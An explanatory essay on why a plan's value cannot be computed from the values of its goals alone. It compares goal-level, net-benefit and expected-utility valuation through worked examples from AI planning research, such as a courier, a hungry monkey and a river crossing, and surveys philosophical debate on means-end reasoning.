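# Why the value of a plan cannot be reduced to the values of its goals taken in isolation

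## What does it mean to value a plan by its goals?

An agent, such as a person, a firm or a robot, can rank its possible plans by looking only at the goals each one serves. It decides how much each goal is worth, estimates how likely each plan is to achieve them, and picks the plan with the best total. This natural method takes little work and matches the way people usually explain their plans to each other. Researchers in artificial intelligence long built planning programs around an even simpler version of it. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, instead ranks plans by everything that would follow from carrying them out. The two methods can rank plans differently, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued about when and why since at least the early 1990s.

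### Outcomes, goals and plans

An outcome is everything the agent cares about that results from carrying out a plan, including how the result came about. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) tried to ground the goals of planning programs in decision theory. They let an outcome be either the final state of the world or the whole history of states over the agent's lifetime. They require only that the description of outcomes distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. If a traveller minds being seasick, arriving sick and arriving well are different outcomes, even if the quay is the same.

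A goal is much coarser, because it only divides the possible outcomes into those that satisfy a condition the agent wants satisfied and those that don't. Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with the hungry monkey, a familiar character in AI planning exercises, whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how many it got, how good they were, whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas.

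So "wants satisfied" has to mean something fairly weak, roughly that if two outcomes are alike in every other respect, the agent likes the one that satisfies the goal at least as much as the one that does not. In everyday speech, having a goal also partly means having set about pursuing it. Wellman and Doyle separate this commitment from desirability, and only desirability matters here.

A plan is a sequence or structured set of actions that an agent can adopt and carry out. It may include conditions, such as "if the bridge is out, turn back". In a perfectly predictable world, each plan leads from a given situation to exactly one outcome, so an agent that can rank outcomes can rank plans. Under uncertainty, each plan gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent has to rank the distributions.

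### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists value a plan by its expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. A plan's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so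 the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

The usual way to determine the size of a gap between two utilities is with lotteries, an approach that goes back to Frank Ramsey and then to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of somebody who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the person finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. On a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and every comparison of expected utilities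 stays the same.

A utility thus has meaning only relative to the utilities of the agent's other outcomes, so it is neither a sum of money nor a score that an outcome has by itself. It also need not measure self-interest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can prefer giving money to charity over lavish dinners, and its utilities will then reflect that preference.

### How classical planning judges a plan

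Automated planning is the branch of AI that builds programs to work out what to do. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes classical planning as the search for a sequence of actions that turns a given initial state into one that satisfies a goal condition, in a deterministic and fully observable environment. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a current textbook, lists further simplifications: a finite and static world, a single actor, no simultaneous actions, no events outside the actor's control, and the same cost for every action. A solution is any sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. In one of his examples, a robot holds a container at one loading dock, and the goal is for the container to be at the neighbouring dock. Moving across and putting the container down is a solution because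 it leaves the container at the neighbouring dock, regardless of what happens during the move.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) spells out the value judgement in this definition. Planning researchers generally treat all plans that satisfy the goal as equally good, and as better than any plan that does not. Many also prefer shorter or lower-cost plans. The definition is still in use. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) counts as a plan any action sequence whose end state contains the goal, and calls the lowest-cost such sequence optimal. But cost here only decides between plans that all reach the goal. A program built to this definition will return the lowest-cost plan that works, even if that cost is so high that a sensible person would drop the goal.

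According to the philosopher John Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, classical planners assume that the agent knows all the consequences of its actions in any circumstances, and that "all that is important about a plan is that it achieves its goal." He allows that a programmer might pretend the first assumption holds if the domain is narrow enough, but not for an agent at large in a complicated world. Against the second, he says it is generally recognised that the value of a goal has to be weighed against the cost of achieving it. He counts as costs both execution costs, which are what carrying out a plan uses up (time, money, effort, wear) whether or not it succeeds, and side effects, which are good or bad results that are neither the goal nor part of the execution cost.

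A planning method can drop the assumption of full knowledge and still assume that only the goal matters. Boutilier and colleagues describe a kind of probabilistic planning from the mid-1990s that does this. Actions have uncertain effects, and the planner searches for any plan that reaches the goal with at least a required probability. They note that if the planner instead looked for the plan with the highest probability, the best plan could be infinitely long when the agent cannot fully observe the state of the world. This could happen because an agent that cannot tell whether it has succeeded can always raise its chances a little by trying again, and if actions carry no penalty, it never has a reason to stop.

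### Three ways to put a number on a plan

Suppose an agent has goals G₁, G₂ and so on, and is considering a plan p. Goal-level valuation gives the plan the value

Σᵢ P(Gᵢ | p) × v(Gᵢ)

where P(Gᵢ | p) is the probability that the plan achieves goal Gᵢ, and v(Gᵢ) is what that goal is worth. With a single goal and only the probabilities 0 and 1, this reduces to the classical judgement that plans either work or do not. In its general form it is more flexible, since an agent can use it to trade a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. A 10 per cent chance of something worth 1,000 beats a certainty of something worth 50.

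Net-benefit valuation subtracts a fixed cost c(a) for each action a in the plan:

Σᵢ P(Gᵢ | p) × v(Gᵢ) − Σₐ c(a)

The name comes from AI planning, where researchers mostly study the version without uncertainty. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) defines the utility of a plan as the total utility of the "soft" goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions. Soft goals are worth something but are not compulsory. The International Planning Competition of 2008 had a track for problems of this kind. This definition is an advance on the classical judgement because it allows for a goal that is worth less than the actions needed to achieve it. If no goal is compulsory and none holds at the start, doing nothing scores 0, and a plan whose actions cost more than its goals are worth scores below 0.

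Still, the advance is smaller than it looks, because Keyder and Geffner prove that every problem of this kind is equivalent to a classical one with action costs. Their conversion makes each soft goal compulsory but gives the planner two ways to satisfy it at the end. If the plan has achieved the goal, the planner can collect it at no cost. If not, the planner can forgo it at a cost equal to the goal's value. Say there are two soft goals, worth 8 and 5, and a plan costs 3 and achieves only the first. Its net benefit is 8 − 3 = 5. In the converted problem, the same plan costs 3 for its actions plus 5 for the goal it forgoes, or 8 in total. For any plan the two figures sum to 13, the total value of the goals, so the plan with the lowest cost in the converted problem is also the best plan in the original. The conversion also works in practice. With it, an ordinary cost-minimising planner solved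 78 of the competition's 180 net-benefit problems, while the winner of the track had solved 71 in their original form. Net-benefit planning therefore stays within the classical framework, with a fixed value for every goal and a fixed cost for every action.

Expected utility has a different sort of object in the sum:

Σₒ P(o | p) × u(o)

Here o ranges over whole outcomes, and u(o) is the utility of each outcome as a whole. Pollock calls the result "expected value". Boutilier and colleagues use the same form, with a value for each complete history of states and actions. Their running example is an office robot that fetches mail. In one version, the robot earns 10 for every stage at which no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, which comes to 20 over a short run with one delivery. Subtracting 1 for each action other than standing still reduces the total to 16. So far this is a sum of fixed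 amounts, much like net benefit.

But the robot's user might also want no letter to sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. This wish concerns a stretch of time, so a reward for being in a single state can't capture it unless the designer adds the waiting time to the state's description. A utility for whole histories can capture it without this addition.

### What "in isolation" means

The question is whether goal-level valuation or net-benefit valuation can stand in for expected utility. To do so, it must rank the agent's plans in the same order, but it need not assign them the same numbers, since the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary.

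There are good reasons to use goals as a stand-in for preferences over outcomes. A goal can be written in one line, whereas the outcomes that satisfy it may be too many to count. Wellman and Doyle criticise goals but still regard them as a useful computational approximation to an agent's preferences. *Utility-Directed Planning*, a paper on making optimal planning practical, reports that planning researchers were slow to adopt utilities because they commonly thought optimising was harder than satisfying a goal.

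Whether the approximation is safe depends on what "in isolation" means. An agent values a goal in isolation if it fixes v(G) before it knows which plan it will use, in what circumstances the plan will run, and which other goals it will achieve. Pollock writes U(G/C) for the utility of a goal G in a circumstance C that the plan makes probable. To value the goal in isolation is to assume that this number is the same for every C. Pollock says that most of the literature on decision-theoretic classical planning assumes fixed values for goals and a constant cost for each action, and he thinks that for an agent in a realistic environment these assumptions often fail to be "even good approximations."

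Without this restriction, the question would be nearly trivial. An agent could reset v(G) after inspecting each plan and include the banana peel, the delay and everything else in the "value of the goal", which would then be the utility of the outcome under another name. The formulas also add the values of separate goals, which requires a condition called additive independence.

### A courier with a parcel

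A small example makes the three valuations easier to compare. A courier's only goal is for a parcel to arrive, and the courier values its arrival at 100. The courier can attempt the delivery in three ways or stay at home. All figures are on the courier's own utility scale.

| Plan | Probability that the parcel arrives | Execution cost | Crop damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ring road | 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
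| Take a shortcut across a planted field | 0.99 | 10 | 60 |
| Hire a helicopter | 1.00 | 120 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The courier bears the execution cost whether or not the parcel arrives, and the shortcut flattens the crops either way. The crops may well belong to somebody else, but the damage counts because the courier cares about it, and the lottery test measures how much. Leaving driving costs aside, delivering the parcel but ruining the crops is worth 100 − 60 = 40, so the courier would find it exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a harmless arrival and a 60 per cent chance of nothing.

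The four plans have six possible outcomes between them: two for the ring road, two for the shortcut, and one each for the helicopter and staying at home. The parcel arrives in three of the six. The courier needs only the 100 and the column of probabilities to work out a goal-level valuation. Net-benefit valuation also uses the execution costs, and only expected utility takes the crop damage into account.

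## How do execution costs and side effects change which plan is best?

The courier's parcel is worth 100. For the ring road, goal-level valuation gives 0.95 × 100 = 95. Net-benefit valuation subtracts the execution cost of 20, leaving 75. The ring road damages no crops, so its expected utility is also 75.

| Plan | Goal-level valuation | Net-benefit valuation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
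| Hire a helicopter | 100 | −20 | −20 |
| Take a shortcut across a planted field | 99 | 89 | 29 |
| Take the ring road | 95 | 75 | 75 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan differs in each column. A courier who considers only the goal hires the helicopter, one who also subtracts execution costs drives across the field, and one who counts the crops as well takes the ring road. The final ranking of the three delivery plans is the exact reverse of the first. The helicopter ends up worse than doing nothing, because it is certain to achieve a goal worth 100 but uses up 120 to do so.

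Choosing the helicopter is a worse mistake than choosing the shortcut, because its expected utility is 95 below the ring road's, while the shortcut's is 46 below. Subtracting execution costs therefore helps a good deal, even though the courier still takes the shortcut through the field. But the shortcut leads the ring road by only 14 before crop damage is counted, so any damage above 14 makes the ring road the better plan.

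Goal-level valuation can also get the order right. If all costs are certain, plan p is better than plan q when

[P(G | p) − P(G | q)] × v(G) > C(p) − C(q)

where C is a plan's execution cost plus the cost of its side effects. The left side grows with the value of the goal and the right side does not. If the parcel were worth more than 1,250, the shortcut's extra four percentage points would justify its extra 50 in costs. Above 5,000, the helicopter's last percentage point would justify another 50, and the whole goal-level order would be correct. A courier carrying a donor organ might well be in that position, but probably not one carrying a box of books.

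### Why each cost needs its own probability

The courier's table treats every cost as certain, but an agent pays some costs only if the plan succeeds, some only if it fails, and some whatever happens. Pollock says that an agent has to discount execution costs by their probabilities, just as it discounts the value of the goal. These probabilities often differ. Suppose a plan has a 10 per cent chance of achieving something worth 100, and costs 20 whether or not it works. The plan is worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. An agent that also multiplied the cost by the chance of success would get 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8, and might adopt the plan by mistake.

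The most obvious costs are the resources a plan uses. An agent rarely carries out every action in a plan with conditions, so it should weight each action's cost by the probability of carrying it out. The cost of a single action may also be uncertain. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022) gives the example of choosing between a highway and a shortcut when traffic on both is uncertain. The paper concerns hierarchical task network planning, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Existing planners of this type give each action a single cost, which suits only a risk-neutral agent, one that cares about the average cost and not the spread. Suppose a driver is making a delivery, and the highway always takes 30 minutes while the shortcut takes 10 or 50 with equal probability. Both average 30 minutes, but if the recipient goes out after 40, the highway is the safer choice because the shortcut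 has a one in two chance of getting the driver there too late.

Opportunity costs are what an agent gives up because a plan ties up time, money or equipment. Pollock lists them among the costs of side effects, since carrying out one plan can make another impossible, harder or more expensive. If the ring road keeps the van out until noon, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a job worth 30 will come in before then, the courier should subtract 12 from the value of the ring road plan. The amount depends on what else the agent plans to do, and it should include only opportunities outside the comparison. Subtracting the value of the missed shortcut as well would count the shortcut twice, because comparing the two plans already accounts for giving one of them up.

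Other side effects may have probabilities unrelated to the goal. If the ground is frozen, the van may cross the field without doing any harm. The shortcut is worth 89 minus 60 times the chance of damage, so it beats the ring road if that chance is below 14/60, or about 23 per cent. Good side effects add to a plan's value in the same way. If the ring road passes a warehouse that has a return load worth 20 on half of all days, the ring road gains 10 on average, although neither the return load nor the frost makes the parcel more likely to arrive.

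An agent can also keep incurring execution costs after a plan has failed. Pollock imagines a plan in which one step is to phone a friend and ask him to do something. The agent may be unable to check whether the friend does it, so it continues with the plan. If he hasn't done it, the later steps still incur their full execution costs but contribute nothing to the goal. Pollock suggests that a plan should include any checks on progress as explicit steps, because checking can change the plan's expected value.

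### The hungry monkey

Feldman and Sproull (1977) worked through costs of this kind in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, an early attempt to bring utilities into a planning program. Their example, which Wellman and Doyle later borrowed, is a hungry monkey in a room where bananas hang out of reach. The monkey can get them by standing on a box. A classical planner finds the plan of walking to the box, pushing it under the bananas, climbing up and eating. If there are four boxes, the planner can find four such plans, all equally good by its definition.

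Feldman and Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and giving up a utility of 0. Walking costs 1 per unit of distance, pushing a box costs 10 per unit, climbing costs 20 and eating costs 5. Of the four boxes, box B is best, costing 13 to reach and 36 to push into place. If pushing cost the same as walking, box C would be best. The goal is the same for all four boxes, and so far every plan is certain to work, so the ranking depends only on the costs.

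They then made some of the boxes out of cardboard, which collapses under the monkey. If each box has a 0.8 chance of being wooden, and the monkey gives up after a collapse, the plan to use box B has an expected utility of

0.8 × (200 − 5) − 13 − 36 − 20 = 87

The monkey incurs the cost of walking, pushing and climbing whatever the box is made of, but it incurs the cost of eating only if the box holds. The planner can now also weigh cost against reliability. Using C costs about 21 more than using B, and the monkey stands to gain 195 from a box that holds. C is therefore the better choice when its chance of being wooden exceeds B's by more than about 0.11 (21/195).

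Feldman and Sproull next let the monkey test a box before relying on it. It can inspect the box from across the room, which costs 20 and is right 90 per cent of the time, or walk up and thump it, which costs 10 and is always right. If the monkey gives up whenever a test or a climb goes badly, the four possible strategies for box B compare as follows.

| Strategy for box B | Chance of eating | Expected utility |
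|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.80 | 87 |
| Thump the box before pushing it | 0.80 | 88 |
| Inspect it from across the room | 0.72 | 69 |
| Inspect it, then thump it | 0.72 | 63 |

Thumping the box doesn't improve the monkey's chance of eating, so valuing the plan by its goal alone gives 160 with or without the thump. But thumping is worthwhile because it reveals a cardboard box, which would make the plan fail. Without the test, the monkey would incur another 56 in pushing and climbing costs before finding out. The box is cardboard a fifth of the time, so thumping saves 11.2 on average and costs 10. The net gain of 1.2 would vanish if the bananas hung closer to the box, since the monkey would have less pushing to avoid.

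A fallback adds more than the test does. If the monkey doesn't thump the box but is ready to clear away the wreckage and try box C, the expected utility rises from 87 to 96. With both a test and a fallback it reaches 105, the highest value Feldman and Sproull found. The plan that began as "walk, push, climb, eat" now includes a test and another box to try if the first one fails it. A planner that considered only the goal would also include a fallback, because it raises the chance of eating, but it would do so however much work it took. It would also have no reason to thump the first box before pushing it if it could try another one after a collapse anyway.

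Feldman and Sproull acknowledge some of the model's limits. Adding up separate costs cannot express an aversion to risk, so they suggest putting the total through a curved function. The utility becomes f(ΣC + U), where ΣC is the sum of the costs, entered as negative numbers, and U is the value of the result. (They call the curve convex, but the usual term today for a curve that expresses aversion to risk is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less.) They also concede that decision theory adds little where costs are insignificant or all solutions are equally welcome. Someone who wants a theorem proved, for example, may not care whether the proof is the shortest one. In such cases the right side of the inequality above is close to zero, and a planner can safely choose by the goal alone.

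### Partial success, lateness and everything else

The monkey either eats or goes hungry, and eating is worth 200 however long it takes. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) wanted a utility function that could distinguish between plans that reach the same goal, while still giving a planning program a goal to aim for. Their field usually ignored such differences. In the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems conferences, they found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly, and 55 of these treated every plan that reached the goal as equally good.

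According to Haddawy and Hanks, maximising the probability of the goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if every outcome that satisfies the goal has the same utility, and every outcome that does not has the same lower utility. For the courier, a delivery that ruins the crops is worth only 40. Leaving driving costs aside, suppose the courier can choose between a plan that is certain to deliver the parcel and ruin the crops and one that delivers it harmlessly with probability 0.999 and otherwise achieves nothing. The first plan is more likely to succeed, but its expected utility is 40, compared with 99.9 for the second. Any difference in utility between two successful outcomes, however small, allows such a reversal if the risk of failure is small enough. Differences in utility between failed outcomes can also cause reversals.

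In its simplest form, their own utility function for an outcome o is

u(o) = k₁U₁(o) + … + kₙUₙ(o) + k_R U_R(o)

Each Uᵢ measures how well the outcome satisfies goal i, and each k is a weight. The last term, the residual, covers whatever the plan uses up or produces apart from its goals, such as time, fuel, equipment wear, and money lost or gained. The simple sum requires additive independence, but Haddawy and Hanks also give a more general version in which the terms can multiply one another.

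A goal in this model can be partly satisfied, and the planner's user decides how much partial satisfaction is worth. If the goal is to have block B on top of a red block, an outcome with B on something that isn't red might score 0.7. If the goal is to have a truck both loaded and fuelled by seven in the morning, the score can stay at 0 unless both conditions hold.

Weights on time can make a plan's score depend on how late it achieves its goal. In one example from Haddawy and Hanks, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse within 240 minutes, and a delivery after 280 minutes is worthless. They divide the 40 minutes in between into one-minute slots with weights of 40/820, 39/820 and so on down to 1/820. Each ton scores ten times the weight of the slot in which it arrives, and anything early counts in the first slot. Suppose two plans are both certain to deliver two tons.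 The first has an even chance of delivering both tons in the first slot or one ton in each of the first two slots. The second has a 40 per cent chance of delivering both in the first slot and a 60 per cent chance of delivering both in the second. Their expected scores are 39.75/41 and 39.4/41, so the first plan is slightly better, though a planner that counted only tons delivered would rank them equally.

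The full version of the example adds fuel as the residual, with a weight of 0.02, and choices about vehicles and routes. One road to the farm always takes 30 minutes. The other usually takes 15, but there is a 20 per cent chance that construction work will raise that to 45. An open truck is easy to load, but the mountain road crushes a fifth of its tomatoes, and on the valley road the sun may spoil a tenth. A closed truck protects the tomatoes but sometimes takes longer to load. The best of the 41 possible plans is to take the road that may have construction work, drive the closed truck over the mountain, and then go back and do the mountain run again. Driving to the farm and stopping there is worse than doing nothing, because it burns fuel and delivers no tomatoes, but scoring plans only by the chance of a delivery would give both zero.

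In *Utility-Directed Planning*, Williamson and Hanks (1994) tested the common belief that optimising is harder than satisfying a goal. Their program, PYRRHUS, uses a restricted version of the same utility function and assumes that the effects of actions are certain. The value of a goal stays constant until its deadline and declines afterwards, and the residual falls as the plan uses more resources. For each incomplete plan, the program calculates the most that any completion could be worth, and drops the plan if it has already found one worth more.

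Haddawy and Hanks report that in tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems, finding the best plan was significantly easier than finding any working plan when the deadline was so early that every plan would miss it. It was consistently harder when the deadline was so late that any minimal workable plan would meet it. So counting costs doesn't always make planning slower, though 13 problems of one type, in a world without uncertainty, are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

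### Why cost cannot be only a tie-breaker

One compromise is to choose the plan with the highest probability of success and break ties by choosing the plan with the lowest cost. Planning researchers call this the dual criterion. The rule is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. It is attractive because the agent never has to decide how much cost a given chance of success is worth.

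Putting the probability of reaching the goal first also avoids a technical problem. The standard approach to problems of this kind is to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal. Crispino, Freire and Delgado explain that this is not well defined when the agent cannot avoid the risk of a dead end, a state from which it can never reach the goal.

Under the dual criterion, the courier hires the helicopter. The probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00 don't tie, so the courier never compares costs and ends up with −20. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that mistakes of this type can be arbitrarily large. For any gain in probability, however small, and any extra cost, however large, they can construct a problem in which the dual criterion favours a plan that improves the chance of success by less than that gain and adds more than that cost. The construction needs only two actions, one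 that is certain to reach the goal but is very expensive, and one that costs 1 and almost always reaches it.

They also give a less extreme pair of plans. One reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and the other with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. An agent that follows the dual criterion chooses the first, accepting 999 in extra cost for one more percentage point of probability. If cost is subtracted from utility whether or not the plan succeeds, this is worthwhile only if the goal is worth more than 99,900. With a goal worth 10,000, the first plan has an expected utility of 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000, and the second has 8,900 − 1 = 8,899.

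Some goals may matter so much that no saving could make up for failing to achieve them. Freire and Delgado allow for this in their criterion, GUBS ("Goals with Utility-Based Semantic"). The utility of an outcome is f(C), which falls as the total cost C rises but stays within a fixed range, plus a constant K if the agent reaches the goal. If K is larger than the whole range of f, the agent prefers every success to every failure, whatever their costs. A courier with these preferences would rather hire the helicopter than leave the parcel undelivered.

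Even this courier need not follow the dual criterion. Let f(C) be e^(−0.1C), the function that Freire and Delgado use in their experiments, which falls from 1 towards 0, and let K be 2. In their model a failed attempt can accumulate costs without limit, so we give it a utility of 0. If success costs exactly 1,000 under the expensive plan and 1 under the cheap one, f is practically 0 for the first and about 0.905 for the second. The expected utilities are then 0.90 × 2 = 1.80 for the expensive plan and 0.89 × 2.905, or about 2.59, for the cheap one. If K is above 89, the agent keeps the plan with the 0.90 chance whatever the costs. But no fixed K reproduces the dual criterion in every problem, because for any K, two plans' chances of success can be so close that cost decides between them. Preferring every success to every failure doesn't determine how much extra cost the agent should accept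 for a slightly better chance of success.

Freire and Delgado illustrate the difference with a person who wants to cross a river that runs towards a waterfall. The person can walk a long way upstream to a bridge, or walk part of the way and swim. The further they walk before swimming, the smaller the risk of going over the falls. In the simulation, the bridge route costs 201 and is certain to succeed, so the dual criterion always selects it. The simulation used three strengths of current, which swept the swimmer downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 at each step. With K equal to the full range of f, the chance of getting across stayed above 0.96 in all three. The bridge was the best choice only in the strongest current, and in the other two the swimmer's chance of success was very close to 1.

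A drawback of GUBS is that the planner has to keep track of the cost the agent has already incurred. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* points out that the best policy under this criterion can depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. Past cost matters because f flattens as the total rises. Going from a cost of 0 to 10 lowers f by about 0.63, while going from 100 to 110 hardly changes it. If costs were just added up, past cost would be the same for every option and would drop out of the comparison. Under GUBS, two people standing at the same spot on the riverbank, with the same goal and the same chances ahead of them, can have different best plans because one of them walked further to get there.

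## Does the worth of an end carry over to the means?

The courier, the hungry monkey and the person on the riverbank all reason from something they want to something they could do about it, which philosophers call practical reasoning. Its simplest form is "I want G; doing A would bring about G; so I should do A". The courier wants the parcel to arrive, notices that driving across the field would get it there, and concludes that they should drive across it. If this inference were sound, the worth of a goal would carry over to anything that achieved it. But as Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental*, the means to an end may be wicked or crazy, and then the agent ought not to take them. Philosophers disagree about where the inference goes wrong and how much of an end's worth carries over to the means.

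### Kenny's logic of plans

In *Practical Inference* (1966), the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that reasoning about what to do has its own logic. Deduction preserves truth, so true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Practical reasoning, on Kenny's account, preserves satisfactoriness. A plan is satisfactory relative to a set of wants if carrying it out would satisfy every want in the set, and a good practical inference never leads from a satisfactory plan to an unsatisfactory one.

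This logic reverses the rules of deduction. If a courier has delivered a parcel and a letter, it follows that the courier has delivered a parcel, but not the other way round. With plans, we can reason from delivering the parcel to delivering both. A plan to deliver both is satisfactory for somebody who wants the parcel delivered, but a plan to deliver only the parcel isn't satisfactory for somebody who wants both.

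Adding a want can therefore turn a satisfactory plan into an unsatisfactory one. Suppose the ring road, the shortcut and the helicopter are all certain to get the parcel there. If the courier wants only that the parcel arrive, all three plans are satisfactory. If the courier also wants the crops to survive, the shortcut becomes unsatisfactory. If the courier wants to spend less than 100 as well, the helicopter becomes unsatisfactory too. These changes don't reveal a mistake in the earlier reasoning, since the shortcut would still deliver the parcel.

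Deduction never works like this. If every courier has a licence and Ann is a courier, then Ann has a licence, and no further information about Ann can cancel the conclusion unless it shows that one of the premises was false. Write S(W) for the set of plans that are satisfactory relative to the wants W, and D(P) for the set of conclusions that follow from the premises P. Then

S(W ∪ {w}) ⊆ S(W), but D(P) ⊆ D(P ∪ {p})

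A new want can only shorten the list of satisfactory plans, whereas a new premise can only lengthen the list of conclusions. An agent can be sure that a plan will stay satisfactory only if its list of wants is complete.

Kenny's logic allows plans that do far more than a want requires. A plan to deliver a parcel and then burn down the depot is satisfactory relative to the want that the parcel arrive, and only a further want can rule it out. Satisfactoriness also doesn't come in degrees, so if the courier wants the parcel to arrive, the crops to survive and the van to stay in the garage, there may be no satisfactory plan. The logic then doesn't help the courier decide which want to give up, because that depends on how strong the wants are.

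Some philosophers doubt that plans need a special logic. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, holds that the deductive part of practical reasoning uses only the standard principles that apply to statements of fact. The courier's inference is invalid by those principles. The premises "the parcel will arrive" and "if I drive across the field, the parcel will arrive" don't imply that the courier will drive across the field, because the parcel could get there some other way. The courier would need another premise, such as that the field is the best route, and could establish it only by comparing the routes. Other philosophers accept that practical reasoning is different but question whether it mirrors theoretical reasoning. Small (2022) opens *The Practicality of Practical Inference* with Anselm Müller's remark that the idea of a mirror image between the two "must be qualified".

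### What an end passes on

Much of the more recent debate is about reasons, which can be stronger or weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the common view that reasons "transmit" from ends to means. On this view, a reason to achieve an end gives rise to a reason to take the means. An end in this debate is usually an action, such as going to Oxford, but it plays the same role as a goal.

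The reason to take the means has to come from whatever makes the end worth achieving. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison somebody just by making it his goal to kill him. *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020) similarly objects that if pursuing an end were itself a reason to take the means, people could create reasons for themselves by an act of will.

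Raz's own version, the facilitative principle, is that someone with an undefeated reason to do something (one that no competing reason beats) has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. A person with such a reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive there, take the train, take the bus, or ask a friend for a lift. These reasons needn't be equally strong, and none need be as strong as the reason to be in Oxford, because each plan has its own disadvantages and extra advantages. Even a duty to be in Oxford by noon creates only a reason to buy a train ticket, not a duty to buy one, since the bus may be better.

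An end gives an agent some reason to take a means to it, but does not establish that the agent should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying there is a sufficient means, one that guarantees the end, but the flight costs more than the job would pay, and a merchant ship offers free passage. The person therefore ought to take the job but ought not to fly there.

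A necessary means is harder to deal with, because an agent who rejects it has to give up the end as well. The encyclopedia gives the example of a college that can change its policy only by unanimous agreement, and an old don who resists every change. The only way to improve the policy is to kill him. Somebody who thinks that an "ought" always passes to a necessary means can avoid recommending murder by replying that if improving the policy requires killing the don, nobody ought to improve it. But then whether the end is worth pursuing depends on the means it requires.

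When a competing end has a stronger case, a person can also have a reason to pursue an end but no reason to take the means to it. Raz imagines having time for one of three good films, A, B and C, when the case for A or B is stronger than the case for C. He still has a reason to see C, because it is a good film, but he has no reason to buy a ticket for it today.

None of this explains why it seems irrational to intend an end and refuse the only means to it, even if the end is worthless. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but doesn't intend ever to make one. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, holds that rationality imposes a conditional requirement that if people intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, they intend the means. The woman can comply by deciding to make an offer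 or by giving up on the car. Raz objects that if there is a reason to comply, and making an offer is one way to do so, then she has a reason to make an offer, even if buying the car is pointless. He thinks the fault lies instead in how she is thinking. On both accounts she can correct the problem by dropping the end, so the demand for consistency doesn't show that the means is worth taking.

### How much depends on the odds

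Raz says that people have reason to pursue a plan only while it is feasible and offers "reasonable chances" of success. If his grandmother lives on Easter Island and he has a reason to visit her today, he normally has a reason to buy a plane ticket. If a strike has grounded flights, he still has a reason to visit her but no reason to buy the ticket.

This suggests a threshold. Niko Kolodny, in *Instrumental Reasons* (2018), prefers a sliding scale, on which the strength of the reason for the means depends on the strength of the reason for the end and on the probability that the means helps bring it about. An example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter shows why the probability matters. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, and he can't do so without accepting, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch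 is in the same position except that she is very likely to write it.

Suppose the review is worth 100, and accepting without writing it is worth −30 because the editor could have asked somebody else. If Procrastinate has a 10 per cent chance of writing the review after accepting, accepting is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 30 = −17. If Dispatch has a 90 per cent chance, accepting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87. They have the same end and the same necessary means, but only Dispatch should accept.

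Benjamin Kiesewetter rejects this conclusion. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter thinks that "oughts" should never conflict, and that Procrastinate therefore ought to accept. White (2016) replies in *Transmission Failures* that the principles behind this argument need qualification. The main question is whether Procrastinate may treat his own unreliability as a fact to plan around. The calculation above assumes he may, and its advice seems safer for an editor who needs a review.

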